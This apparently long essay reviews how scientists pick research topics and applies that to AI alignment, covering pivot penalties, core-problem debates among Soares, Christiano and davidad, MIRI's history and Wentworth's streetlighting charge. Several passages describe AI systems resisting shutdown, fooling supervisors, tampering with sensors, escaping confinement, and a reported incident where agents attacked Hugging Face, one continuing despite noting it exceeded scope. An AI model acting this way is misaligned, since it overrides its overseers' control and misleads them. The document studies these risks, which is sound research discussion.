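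*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that even applicants to doctoral programmes, who have little expertise or reputation to leave behind, face a penalty in admissions if they want to change discipline. The penalty is roughly three quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline. This is only suggestive evidence that the letter helps, because applicants who can obtain one may differ in other ways too. Applicants who changed discipline and enrolled were less likely than others to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptionally successful work.

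Mattsson and Shibayama (2025), in *Shaping scientific careers*, found that trying out several topics during training helps young scientists develop creative skills they can use on other topics, with effects that last more than ten years after they switch. A student who tries different problems within a discipline keeps most of the relevant training, whereas someone who changes discipline may have to start again.

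### Where high-energy physicists went

Gautheron examined what researchers do when their whole field changes. Physicists began experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, the largest particle accelerator ever built, in 2010, but they have found nothing in its data that their existing theory did not predict. Meanwhile, they gained new sources of evidence in gravitational waves and underground searches for dark matter, the unseen material that most astronomers think makes up much of the universe.

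To see how theorists responded, Gautheron identified 15 research areas from the vocabulary of 186,162 abstracts, then compared what 2,094 physicists worked on in 2000–2009 and in 2015–2019. Most areas were very stable, especially collider physics. But dark matter's share of attention doubled, as physicists moved into it from research on neutrinos and on phenomena that the collider was built to study. String theorists moved towards black holes and a related line of mathematical work on gravity.

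Physicists can often reuse old knowledge when they change topics. One physicist first studied neutrinos from exploding stars and later used neutrinos and gamma rays to search for dark matter. Gautheron calls this "conversion". It takes less effort than "displacement", in which a researcher abandons most of what they know and starts again.

Gautheron describes the movement of the whole group with optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that began with the problem of moving piles of sand with the least effort. Let *T*(*a*, *b*) be the amount of research that moves from area *a* to area *b*, and *c*(*a*, *b*) the cost of learning enough to make that move. The cheapest reorganisation minimises

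total learning cost = Σ *T*(*a*, *b*) × *c*(*a*, *b*)

while every area starts and finishes with the right amount of research. In an invented example, five neutrino physicists and five string theorists have to move, and there are five places each in dark matter and black holes. If a neutrino physicist needs one year to learn about dark matter and three to learn about black holes, and the reverse is true for a string theorist, the cheapest arrangement costs ten years of learning. Sending everyone to the other area would cost 30.

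Gautheron instead used the moves physicists had made between research areas to estimate the costs of moving, and concluded that learning costs shaped the pattern of moves. The method takes the amount of research in each area as given, so it can help explain why neutrino physicists rather than string theorists took up dark matter, but not why dark matter became a priority.

The effort of learning a new field may also affect which answers scientists consider. Some astronomers explain the observations attributed to dark matter by changing the law of gravity instead. Gautheron suggests that particle physicists favour dark matter largely because it extends their previous research, while working on modified gravity would use little of their expertise. If so, researchers' training can influence which theories they favour by influencing which problems they choose.

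Physicists whose co-authors knew about a wider range of areas also changed their interests more, while those with larger networks changed less. The link between social contacts and movement was stronger for moves between distant areas, perhaps because a newcomer has less to learn when a co-author already knows the area. The direction of cause is unclear, because someone who already plans to move may look for collaborators in the new area.

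Foster and colleagues suggested that secure jobs would encourage riskier research. Gautheron found no clear effect of a stable affiliation on how much physicists changed topics, after accounting for career length. But his affiliation data were imprecise, and changing topics is not the same as taking a risk, because a physicist can change topics by following a crowd. He also included only people who had published at least five papers in both periods, which excludes anyone the upheaval drove out of the field. The median member of the group was 23 years into their career by 2015.

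### Supervisors, jobs and standing

Most of these studies begin once a researcher has published something, by which time other people may have made the most important decision. 4gravitons' *Most Academics Don't Choose Their Specialty* (2026), an essay by a scientist turned journalist, argues that many academics reach their specialty through a chain of circumstances. Students find a supervisor in a messy and partly arbitrary way. They then apply for jobs where they have the right qualifications and useful contacts, and interest in the topic is "at best a distant third". In Europe, students often apply for a doctoral project that is already funded, so the topic comes with the job. The essay is based on personal experience, so it cannot show how common this is.

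The available data also limit which problems scientists can work on. High-energy theorists could do little with gravitational-wave observations until the first ones were made, and their interests shifted as new kinds of experiment began. In laboratory sciences and engineering, a student's choice of problem may also depend on a supervisor's equipment and grants.

On this account, each generation of researchers passes its topics to the next. A specialty with many established researchers offers more supervisors, jobs and data, so it attracts more students, some of whom become supervisors. A topic can stay large in this way even if nobody has recently asked whether it deserves so many researchers.

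The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave researchers a more active role in a 1975 article, which described a science as a field where people compete for authority, including the authority to decide what counts as good science. In his account, choosing a topic is an investment that returns recognition from other researchers, who are also competitors. Researchers invest what he called capital, which includes their knowledge, contacts and reputation as well as money. A newcomer can pursue "succession" by working on problems that established figures already value, which offers a fairly safe reward. A newcomer can instead attempt "subversion" by trying to change what the field values, which may bring great standing or none.

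In the published version of their study, Foster and colleagues interpret their results in Bourdieu's terms, with repetition as the safe investment and new links as the risky one. The match is only approximate, since a chemist can report a new link without challenging anybody. Gautheron's finding about large networks also fits Bourdieu's theory, because well-connected physicists have the most to lose if the field's priorities change, but they may also have been satisfied with their topics. The theory is difficult to test because almost any choice can look like an investment afterwards.

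If researchers gain standing when others accept that their topic is important, they have an interest in saying that it is, which raises a problem for the criteria that scientists use. Weinberg made a similar complaint about panels of specialists. Xiang and colleagues add that the value researchers attach to different topics can reproduce inequalities in science, for example when people from some groups more often work on topics with little prestige.

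### Evidence from alignment

Much less is known about how alignment researchers move between topics. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) counts AI safety papers by year and finds that output has grown since 2016, which it attributes partly to the spread of deep learning (the use of large neural networks). It also analyses which terms appear together in titles and abstracts. These analyses show which topics the literature covers, but not how individual researchers move between them.

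Roytburg and Miller come closer to measuring moves between topics, because they track authors. But they mapped who writes with whom, and did not record whether someone moved from, say, interpretability to control. They also left out everyone with only one paper, who made up most of the authors in the collection, because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to study.

No published study appears to follow alignment researchers from topic to topic, estimate a pivot penalty among them, or compare the rewards of familiar and unusual alignment projects. The existing methods would be hard to apply. Jia and colleagues needed 16 papers from each person, and Gautheron needed five from each of two periods several years apart, but few alignment researchers have been in the field long enough to have such a record. Many also publish in blog posts and company reports, which academic databases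 often miss. Researchers could start by sorting alignment papers and posts into the 70 or so agendas in Arb Research's catalogue, then checking which agendas have researchers in common.

The finding most likely to apply to alignment is that the effort of learning a new field discourages researchers from moving, since this doesn't depend on a field's age. An engineer who has trained language models can use most of that knowledge in work on training methods or evaluation, but would need to learn a good deal of mathematics for agent foundations. This could help explain why so many more people work on training methods and evaluation, although companies also offer far more jobs in those areas. It could also influence opinions, since a machine-learning researcher may come to see alignment as a problem for experiments, and a mathematician may come to see it as a problem for theory, partly because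 each can then contribute. Someone could investigate this by comparing researchers' previous specialties with the approaches they now defend, though people may also choose a specialty because of what they already believe.

The advice to take more risks carries over less easily to alignment. In the biomedical simulations, cautious strategies worked well in new fields, where experiments around a few central subjects were still likely to find something. Alignment researchers may therefore be right to concentrate on a few promising methods for now. But alignment is new only in some respects, since many of its researchers use the tools and habits of machine learning, a much older field, and could inherit its crowded topics too. Also, any discovered link counted as a success in the simulations, while an alignment researcher may need to answer one particular question.

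Citation penalties may matter less in alignment than in a university science, because a company or non-profit can hire someone for their skills and ignore a weak citation record. Moving could still set a researcher back if they spend a year becoming competent, particularly if useful results have to arrive before much stronger AI systems do. A loss of citations is also weak evidence of whether the move made those systems safer.

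The number of people in technical AI safety roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, so at least half of those working in 2025 had arrived during the previous three years. Their first choice of topic probably shaped the field more than any later change of topic. The evidence on supervisors, jobs and doctoral admissions is therefore more useful for understanding them than the evidence that established physicists change topics slowly, which is perhaps the least relevant to a field growing this quickly. If newcomers joined each specialty in proportion to the people already there to teach them, interpretability would gain about 15 for every one who entered agent foundations. A student from another discipline who wanted a recommendation from someone in agent foundations would have had very few people to ask.

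## What makes a problem a core problem

A core problem is one that people must solve to reach the field's goal. Many alignment researchers believe that their field has a few core problems and that most of their colleagues work on something else. Eight researchers in agent foundations may be far too few or more than enough, depending on whether alignment requires solving the problems they study.

### Necessary, difficult and fundamental problems

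Suppose that *n* plans would each reach the goal, and that *S*ᵢ is the set of problems people must solve to carry out plan *i*. The core problems are the ones that belong to every set:

core = *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ ∩ … ∩ *S*ₙ

Suppose there are three plans for a safe superintelligent system. In plan A, developers write down what people value, learn to read the system's internal activity, and make sure it lets them shut it down. Plan B requires only the last two. In plan C, developers restrict the system to narrow tasks, check its work, and keep the ability to shut it down. Shutdown is the only thing all three plans need, so it is the only core problem. If plan C turns out not to work, reading internal activity also becomes a core problem. If all three work and someone finds a fourth that works without shutdown, the field has no core problem, although every problem is as hard as before.

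A claim that a problem is core is easier to refute than to prove. One working plan that avoids the problem would refute the claim, while proving it takes an argument about every possible plan, including those nobody has thought of. Researchers who talk about the core of alignment often seem to mean a weaker claim, that nearly all the promising plans share the problem.

A problem's difficulty does not determine whether it is core. Getting fuel was a core problem for anyone who wanted to build a powered aircraft, but it was easy because they could buy it. Explaining consciousness may be harder than anything in alignment, but it may not be a core problem, because developers might control an AI system without solving it.

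Fundamental problems, which concern the concepts a subject is built on, are also different from core problems. Mathematicians used calculus successfully for well over a century before they could define a limit rigorously. Later mathematicians needed those foundations, but astronomers calculated orbits without them.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos used the phrase "hard core" around 1970 for the assumptions that researchers in a programme refuse to give up. For example, when Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's law of gravity and looked for an unseen planet, which they found in 1846 and named Neptune. A core problem is a task rather than a belief, but the belief that everyone must solve it can become part of a group's hard core. Lakatos would then have asked whether the group's adjustments to its other beliefs led to successful new predictions or only explained away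 failures.

### How theories give problems their weight

Another philosopher, Larry Laudan, argued in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that the importance of a scientific problem depends on the theories available. One of his examples is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in water. For most of the nineteenth century, scientists could not agree whether it belonged to biology, chemistry or physics, and few thought it important. After Albert Einstein and Jean Perrin explained that molecules cause the motion by hitting the particles, it became major evidence for atoms and a serious difficulty for physicists who doubted that atoms existed. Laudan concluded that an unsolved problem is often only a potential problem until some theory solves it.

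If he was right, scientists usually recognise the most important problems in hindsight. His account also helps explain why alignment researchers disagree. Someone who expects AI to leap suddenly in capability will worry about whether good behaviour survives the leap, while someone who expects steady progress will worry more about how people can keep judging the work of systems slightly ahead of them.

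Thomas Kuhn described something similar in fields that have no shared paradigm. In the early eighteenth century, some students of electricity treated attraction and the charge produced by rubbing as the basic phenomena. Others thought repulsion was equally basic, and a third group started from conduction. Each school built its theory around the effects it could explain best and left the others for later. The schools began to merge when Benjamin Franklin and his followers explained the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge.

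If Kuhn is right, a young field should have several rival lists of core problems, each suited to the tools of the researchers who hold it. This doesn't show that all the lists are wrong. Franklin's school also started from the effects it preferred, and it did better than its rivals.

### Rival lists for alignment

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2022 that every workable plan will probably have to deal with an AI system's capabilities generalising further than its alignment. He expects that a system will at some point master subjects such as physics and bioengineering well beyond what its training covered. In his view, its skills will carry over to new situations because very different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, but nothing comparable pulls its goals towards what its developers want. Trained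 habits such as accepting shutdown will then break down, because staying switched on is useful for almost any goal. Soares calls this moment the "sharp left turn".

Soares's main analogy is evolution. Natural selection shaped people to reproduce, but once they could reason well they invented contraception. He compares the difficulty of the problem to that of mastering an ordinary scientific field, but he is pessimistic because he thinks almost nobody works on it.

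MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), by the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a much longer list of reasons to expect disaster. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. Christiano accepts that many projects make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because people tend to work on whatever is most tractable. He also accepts that nobody has made sure alignment is soluble, since researchers chose the problem for its importance. But he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from experiments and failures before the first attempt that has to succeed.

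Christiano considers evolution a weak analogy for AI training because developers can deliberately shape what they train, and he prefers the analogy of animal breeding. He expects that humans bred for friendliness would stay friendly across the present range of human behaviour, though they might not far beyond it. He also expects developers to keep training their systems as capability gradually rises, so that good behaviour never has to carry over across one enormous jump in capability. If he is right about that, some plans avoid Soares's problem, and it isn't core.

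Christiano offers ten difficulties, about half of which overlap with Yudkowsky's. For example, an AI system could tamper with the cameras and other sensors that people use to judge it. A system that learns from human ratings will also learn the raters' mistakes. Some harmful actions may have no consequences that people can understand until many years later. Christiano suggests that Yudkowsky's choice of important ideas mostly reflects Yudkowsky's own intellectual interests. Kuhn said something similar about the early electricians.

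The researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, published a third list. In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (davidad, 2023), he names thirteen:

1. Human values are fragile and hard to specify.
2. A system with goals tends to resist correction.
3. Ending the period of danger requires AI with dangerous capabilities.
4. Goals that a system learned in training may fail in new situations.
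5. Systems with very different goals will all find power useful.
6. The plans that people need may be too complex for them to understand.
7. A superintelligent system can fool human supervisors.
8. It can also hack supervising software.
9. People cannot bargain as equals with superintelligent systems.
10. A humanlike mind is not necessarily safe.
11. Somebody else may deploy an unsafe system first.
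12. A confined system may find a way out.
13. Any plan for the whole world should be as fair as possible to everyone.

Dalrymple pairs each problem with a solution from his own proposal, Safeguarded AI, in which a confined system produces plans along with mathematical evidence that they meet a safety specification. Some of the solutions avoid the problem. He proposes not relying on humanlike minds for the most consequential tasks, and he addresses resistance to correction by replacing the shutdown button with a timer. If those solutions succeed, the problems they avoid are not core in the strict sense. In the comments, Dalrymple agreed that the hard part might be a framework for combining scientific models of the world, which is not one of the thirteen problems. *Orthodox Problems* (2025), from Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, counts the research agendas aimed at each problem. It calls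 the list "noncanonical" and attributes it to one particular view of the field.

Other researchers start from different places. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* begins with the difficulty of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. *The hard core of alignment is robustifying RL* places the core in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. A commenter replied that there are several core problems. That is compatible with the definition, since the plans that work may share several problems.

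In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that alignment cannot be solved once and for all. Human values, he argues, differ between people and change over time, partly because of AI. Even with a fixed target, whether a system meets it is undecidable for sufficiently expressive systems, which means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case. Many well-aligned systems could still do harm together, for example through competition.

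Großmann acknowledges that the results on checking concern the worst case, so developers might still be able to check a particular system if they design it to be checked. His argument about groups of systems shows that alignment may not be enough for safety, but it could still be necessary. The argument about changing values is a deeper challenge to the idea of a core problem. If alignment is more like public health than like a mathematical theorem, people have to keep a danger under control indefinitely. Some tasks, such as monitoring, could still be necessary, but people would never finish them.

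### Stating the obstacle or studying failures

Soares followed his essay with a review of other researchers' plans, asking whether each would still work after the sharp left turn. One plan, from Christiano's Alignment Research Center, was to train a "reporter" that truthfully answers questions about what a model knows. Soares objected that a system's new abilities might not come from the training process, much as human technology comes mostly from culture and little from recent genetic changes. Developers might then be unable to correct the system quickly. Its concepts might also change so much that the reporter could no longer interpret them.

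Christiano answered that his group had considered such cases, including ones where a model might search for strategies internally, or where patterns inside it that gain influence might spread by a kind of natural selection. Some raised real problems, but he saw none that ruled out the approach. He asked Soares to describe a specific way an AI system might think that would defeat the reporter.

Soares and Christiano disagreed about method as much as about AI. Soares had identified an obstacle, the sharp left turn, by general reasoning and used it to judge plans. Christiano's group starts with a plan, looks for a concrete story in which it fails, tries to repair the plan, and repeats. Researchers who see many plans fail for the same reason can infer a deeper problem. Christiano knew of no plan that had overcome the concrete difficulties and then failed because of a sharp left turn, so he did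 not think anyone had inferred the turn from a pattern of failures.

A commenter objected that making a vague problem concrete may itself be the hard part, in which case people who work only on concrete problems will never reach it. Christiano replied that he was asking for examples, not formal mathematics. He compared this to cryptography, where researchers improve security by defending against known attacks, even though they know others exist. The commenter mostly accepted this reply.

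Soares's method could find an obstacle that no existing plan has got far enough to meet. It is also easier to misuse, because someone can use a vague obstacle to reject any plan. Soares answered the charge that his claim is unfalsifiable by saying that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as might AI systems that passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he could not specify those thresholds. He admitted that most of the advance evidence he expects has already arrived, so people who doubt him now may keep doubting until it is too late.

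Großmann cites METR's investigation of a more recent incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then recommended continuing because other agents were doing it. Developers can therefore study some kinds of misbehaviour before superintelligence arrives, as Christiano expected. But such incidents don't settle Soares's question of whether the remedies developers find will still work on much stronger systems.

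### Can anyone know a core problem in advance?

Anyone who claims to know a core problem before it is solved assumes several things, including that the goal is clear enough to show which plans would reach it. "Prevent AI from killing everyone" is fairly clear, but "make AI act on human values" is less so, for the reasons Großmann gives. The two goals may also have different core problems.

Showing that a problem is core also requires ruling out plans that would avoid it, including those nobody has proposed. Mathematicians sometimes do this with an impossibility proof. Alignment researchers have mostly argued from general features of intelligence, which is riskier because the theory behind the argument may be wrong. Some claims are hard to refute because they nearly restate the goal. Most plans for building a superintelligent system need to "figure out how to aim optimization," as Soares puts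 it, but this gives a researcher little idea what to work on. More specific claims are more useful, but a new plan is more likely to refute them.

Another premise is that people can describe the problem well enough to recognise a solution. If the description changes whenever somebody proposes a solution, the problem will look permanent whatever happens. Finally, there must be early evidence that the problem has to be solved. Repeated failures at the same point are good evidence, but researchers get it only if they can make attempts and survive the failures.

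The history of gravity shows how a persuasive claim that a problem is central can be wrong. In the seventeenth century, followers of René Descartes held that bodies act on each other only by contact, so the central problem for a theory of the planets seemed to be explaining what pushed them. Isaac Newton's *Principia* (1687) derived the planets' motions from a law of attraction without explaining what caused the attraction. Christiaan Huygens and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz objected, and Newton would have liked to find a cause. Astronomers predicted the planets' positions without one. The Cartesians had a clear problem and a general argument that everyone had to solve it, but the argument assumed that a theory of the planets had to explain their motions mechanically.

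Wilbur Wright correctly identified the core problem of flight. In September 1901, he told engineers in Chicago that inventors needed wings, an engine, and a way to balance and steer. Others had made good progress on wings and engines, he said, so the remaining obstacle was balance and steering. He had studied others' failures, especially those of Otto Lilienthal, who died in a glider crash in 1896. Wright estimated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years of gliding, which was too little practice to learn to balance. The Wright brothers learned to control a glider by twisting its wings, and flew with an engine in December 1903.

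Wright was wrong on some points. His gliders had produced much less lift than he had expected from the published figures, and that autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel to test wings themselves. Balance was also less necessary for a short flight than for a practical aircraft. In January 1908 Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit in France in an aeroplane with no roll control. Aircraft builders widely adopted roll control after Wright demonstrated his machine in France later that year.

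The two cases favour Christiano's method, since Wright inferred his problem from repeated failures and the Cartesians inferred theirs from a general theory. But they are only two cases, and failures were harder to ignore in flight research, because an aircraft that nobody could control visibly crashed. Christiano expects that companies will be able to sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so failures may not force them to attend to it in time. People can have good reason to suspect a core problem in advance, but neither method has yet provided enough support for the certainty that some alignment researchers express.

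### MIRI's attempt to work on the core directly

MIRI has made the longest organised effort to solve what its members considered the core problem. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations.

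Standard theories describe an agent that stands outside its environment, knows all the possibilities and has unlimited time to think. A real AI system is part of the world it reasons about, smaller than that world, and able to alter itself. MIRI's researchers asked how such a system should make decisions, trust its successors, and reason about mathematical facts it has not had time to work out. They also studied corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown. They hoped that understanding these problems would make people less confused about how to direct a powerful mind.

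Their best-known result is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, but a person can know the rules of arithmetic and still be unsure whether a large number is prime. Garrabrant and his colleagues treated probabilities for mathematical statements as prices in a market. On day *n*, each statement φ has a price *P*ₙ(φ) between 0 and 1, and a share in it is worth 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements.

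A trader is any reasonably fast rule for buying and selling shares in response to the prices. Let *T*ᵢ(φ) be the number of shares in φ that it buys on day *i*, with a negative number for a sale. Let *w* be a way of assigning 1 or 0 to every statement that is consistent with what the prover has shown so far. The trader's net worth is then

*W*ₙ(*w*) = Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ Σ_φ *T*ᵢ(φ) × (*w*(φ) − *P*ᵢ(φ))

A trader exploits the market if this value can rise without limit but never falls below some fixed floor, whatever the day and the assignment. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit.

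Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that an algorithm can produce such a market. Each day, it works out how a growing list of traders would respond to every possible set of prices. It limits their possible losses, combines their orders, and finds prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. As a result, the prices settle down over time, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. If no fast rule can predict a certain series of digits of π, the price of "this digit is 7" approaches 0.1. The prices can also reflect a pattern among provable statements well before those statements are proved.

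This was progress on an old question about reasoning, but the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and it doesn't show how to give an AI system one goal instead of another. It could still be a step towards a core problem if developers need a theory of reasoning before they can direct a system that reasons, though nobody has proved that they do.

In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to new, largely unpublished research that sought a basis for alignable AI that didn't rely on today's methods of training neural networks. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reports that this work had "largely failed". Soares could not tell whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. He also thought the work was too slow for a field with a deadline. MIRI continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale, including new mathematical frameworks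 for describing agents and for reasoning when none of one's hypotheses is true.

By 2023 MIRI's leaders thought that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that governments had become more willing to listen. They made policy and public communication their priority. MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June and continue independently. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, team member Abram Demski (2024) wrote that he had been out of a job for over a month and had not secured funding, but was returning to the research. In its first fundraiser in six years, MIRI (2025) described its recent work as warning about the race to superintelligence, and received just over $1.8 million of the $6 million it sought.

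A commenter on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) was puzzled that MIRI would stop sponsoring research on problems it considered necessary when it now wanted a pause in AI development, since the purpose of a pause is to gain time for something. One possible explanation is MIRI's earlier worry about the deadline. In 2022, Soares guessed that work such as Garrabrant's, at its pace over the previous ten years, would take a century to produce enough understanding.

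As early as 2013, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Karnofsky told MIRI's leaders that he and two colleagues often complained to each other about the institute's choices, though he admitted that he didn't really know what it was doing or why. Christiano later made a more specific criticism. Yudkowsky had treated MIRI's failure to find a coherent formula for corrigibility as a sign that the idea was unworkable. Christiano considers the failure weak evidence, because society has spent very little effort on the problem and MIRI would probably also fail at most problems that established fields routinely solve.

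A researcher whom MIRI once supported credits it with important progress but blames it for ignoring earlier research, organising itself poorly and listening too much to its own members. The researcher also thinks MIRI did harm by giving up, because many people concluded that all such work was hopeless. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Soares counted three to six people doing this kind of research in 2022, and their failure to finish does not show whether they had chosen the wrong problem or needed more people and time. MIRI also kept most of its work from 2017 on private, so other researchers cannot examine in detail where it failed.

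## The charge of streetlighting

In an old joke, a drunk man searches for his keys under a street lamp, although he lost them in the park, because the lamp is where the light is. Streetlighting means working where progress is easy to see rather than where the answer is likely to be. John Wentworth accused most alignment researchers of it in *The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 essay on LessWrong, a forum that many of them read. He had hoped for years that the field would agree on its problems and methods and then advance much faster, but by then he thought it was uniting around easy problems instead, and he had more or less given up that hope.

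### The argument

Wentworth did not number his premises, but his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Alignment has some hard problems that people must solve to survive superintelligent AI.
2. Most researchers work on easier problems, and their results bring the hard ones no closer.
3. Researchers with visible results stay in the field and keep their funding, and easier problems give visible results sooner.
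4. Researchers who see no way to start on a hard problem turn away from it by reflex, and justify the choice afterwards.
5. Some people do see ways to start, but this takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, and the field mostly recruits people with less.

He concludes that the field will keep missing its hard problems unless it recruits different people.

Wentworth takes premises 1 and 2 as given. He says that answering every researcher's defence of their own work would take hundreds of pages, so he links to earlier essays, including Soares's review of other people's plans. He also apologises for guessing at what goes on in researchers' heads. The essay therefore mainly explains why streetlighting happens, and it gives little help to a reader who doubts that it does.

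### Do most researchers miss the hard problems?

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, replied to premise 1 by arguing that theorists cannot agree on what the hard problems are. Most people's view of the problem is therefore probably wrong, and someone who sticks to such a view can lose years on an irrelevant question or a doomed approach. Kwa guesses that this stubbornness has harmed alignment about as much as streetlighting. He points to the agendas that leading researchers pursued in 2018, many of which have advanced little. As he understands it, even MIRI took up decision theory partly because it could hire for that more easily than for its other problems.

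Two different lists can both be right if each omits something the other includes. Researchers may also be able to reject some work without a full list. In another discussion, a theorist who shares Wentworth's worry argued that researchers can show that any solution must deal with a certain difficulty, and then rule out every approach that ignores it, without knowing what the solution is. But this works only if the claim about every solution is sound. The Cartesians made the same kind of claim when they mistakenly held that any theory of planetary motion must explain what pushes the planets.

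Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, had some sympathy with premise 2 but did not think it condemned the field. He argued that most work in any field is poor, but a few people do good work. He estimates that at least 90 per cent of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, are useless for building human-level AI, yet AI has advanced alarmingly fast. For years, some language researchers insisted that neural networks only imitated the surface of language and brought real understanding no closer. Their criticisms of particular networks were often fair, but they were wrong to deny that the field was making progress.

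Wentworth answered that he was worried because the poor work in alignment is also the work that other researchers admire and copy. He was not complaining about the amount of it. Gao replied that the same had been true in AI. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model, and hardly anyone noticed the paper that showed how performance improves with model size.

Gao's comparison is a good reason not to infer a lack of progress from a large share of poor work, but it gives less reason to expect the good work to prevail. Many people who doubted larger language models changed their minds because anyone could see the models working. Alignment researchers have no agreed test to show whether a neglected method would work on a superintelligent system.

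In the same exchange, Wentworth said he judges a piece of work by whether it will still matter once people have solved the rest of the problem, after changes that nobody can yet predict. He rejected several popular areas, including research on how people can oversee stronger systems. But he largely exempted interpretability, one of the field's biggest specialties, and said it might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long. His objection to interpretability is therefore about its speed rather than about researchers looking in the wrong place.

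*How Hard a Problem Is Alignment* gives a much more hopeful estimate, based on comparing the effort alignment needs with that of past engineering projects. Its author guesses that the work is 10 to 20 per cent done, partly because some older worries do not apply to language models. If so, ordinary alignment research has brought the goal closer and premise 2 is false. But the figure is a guess, and it makes sense only if progress on alignment adds up bit by bit. The author still expects the field to finish too late at its present pace, and wants the field's growth rate to more than double.

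### Selection by visible results

Wentworth illustrates premise 3 with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report truthfully what it knows. She learns why the problem is hard, realises correctly that she is making no progress, and leaves to work on governance. Bob spends the same months on AI debate and gets some small results. He carries on, and funders keep paying him. They can easily see that he is making progress on something, but they can hardly measure whether it improves humanity's chances of survival.

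An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this could change a field. Fifty newcomers start on hard problems and fifty on easy ones. In each round of funding, 10 per cent of those on hard problems get results, compared with 70 per cent of those on easy ones, and only people with results continue. After the first round, 5 people remain on hard problems and 35 on easy ones.

| | On hard problems | On easy problems | Share on easy problems |
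|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After one round | 5 | 35 | 87.5% |
| After two rounds | 0.5 (on average) | 24.5 | 98% |

The ratio of easy to hard work grows sevenfold each time, so after *n* rounds

share on easy problems = 7ⁿ / (7ⁿ + 1)

In the example, the funders cause the shift by tractability screening, which means dropping problems that show no visible early progress, however important they are. This can happen even if nobody is lazy or prefers easy problems.

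The effect is weaker in a field that keeps recruiting. If another fifty people start on each kind of problem every round, easy work levels off at 75 per cent of the total. But by then about 95 per cent of those who have lasted at least one round work on easy problems, and they are the most likely to supervise newcomers and review grants. If newcomers take up their supervisors' topics, fewer than half will start on hard problems in the next round.

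None of this proves that the field has made a mistake. With these odds, a hard problem is the better bet for a newcomer only if

0.1 × value of a hard result > 0.7 × value of an easy result

which means that a hard result must be worth more than seven times as much as an easy one. Suppose it is worth 20 times as much. Each person who starts on a hard problem then produces 2 units of value on average, compared with 0.7 for each person who starts on an easy one, and the field loses a great deal by driving the first group out. If a hard result is worth only three times as much, the averages are 0.3 and 0.7, and the field is right to let them go. Easy work reaches 98 per cent after two rounds in both cases, because nobody checks the value of a result at any stage. Wentworth accepts this point, and writes that under his selection model the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones.

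The example also treats anyone without early results as a failure. Someone might produce nothing for five rounds and then solve a hard problem in the sixth. In that case the funders are removing people who would have succeeded, and 10 per cent underestimates their chances.

Kwa's main reply to the essay is that tractability is a proper reason to choose a problem. He thinks much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is an efficient way to set priorities, and that it goes wrong only when researchers fail to also consider relevance. For example, he approves of Redwood Research's decision to leave interpretability, because explaining enough of a model's thinking looked too hard and other plans looked workable. The funders in the example consider only tractability, so Kwa could accept the arithmetic and still deny that real funders ignore relevance.

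### Companies and optimistic theories

Selection can also act on theories, and Wentworth gives a special case. The head of an AI company, whom he calls Sam, wants to build human-level AI before his rivals but also needs a safety strategy. He consults two thinkers called Eliezer and Paul, an obvious reference to Yudkowsky and Christiano. According to Eliezer's theory, alignment is very difficult and nobody should race. Sam can just about defend racing with Paul's theory, so he adopts it, and an even more convenient version then spreads through the company. Sam makes the same choice whether he wants a political excuse or is honestly worried and bad at noticing his own bias.

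Kwa, who rejects most of the essay, agrees that people at frontier labs have an incentive to think alignment is easy. The story is plausible, but Sam would choose Paul's theory whether it was right or wrong, so his choice is not evidence for or against it. His choice does affect what researchers work on, because the company will hire people whose projects make sense under the theory it adopted.

### Flinching from a blank wall

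Flinching is faster than selection, taking a few seconds rather than several rounds. Wentworth's third newcomer, Carol, is also working on how to get a model to report what it knows. She notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases nobody would notice anything wrong, so researchers could not learn from their mistakes. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors. Wentworth thinks this is the first time she has considered the core of the problem. She sees no way to begin and returns to an easier question.

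In Wentworth's account, the researcher finds her reasons after choosing a problem. She may add a simplifying assumption and claim that the problem is impossible without it. She may say that an easier version will still be of some use, or that near-term AI systems will solve the harder one. Most often, she does not ask whether her work helps to align a superintelligent system, because her friends act as if it does. If somebody talks her out of one reason, she will find another.

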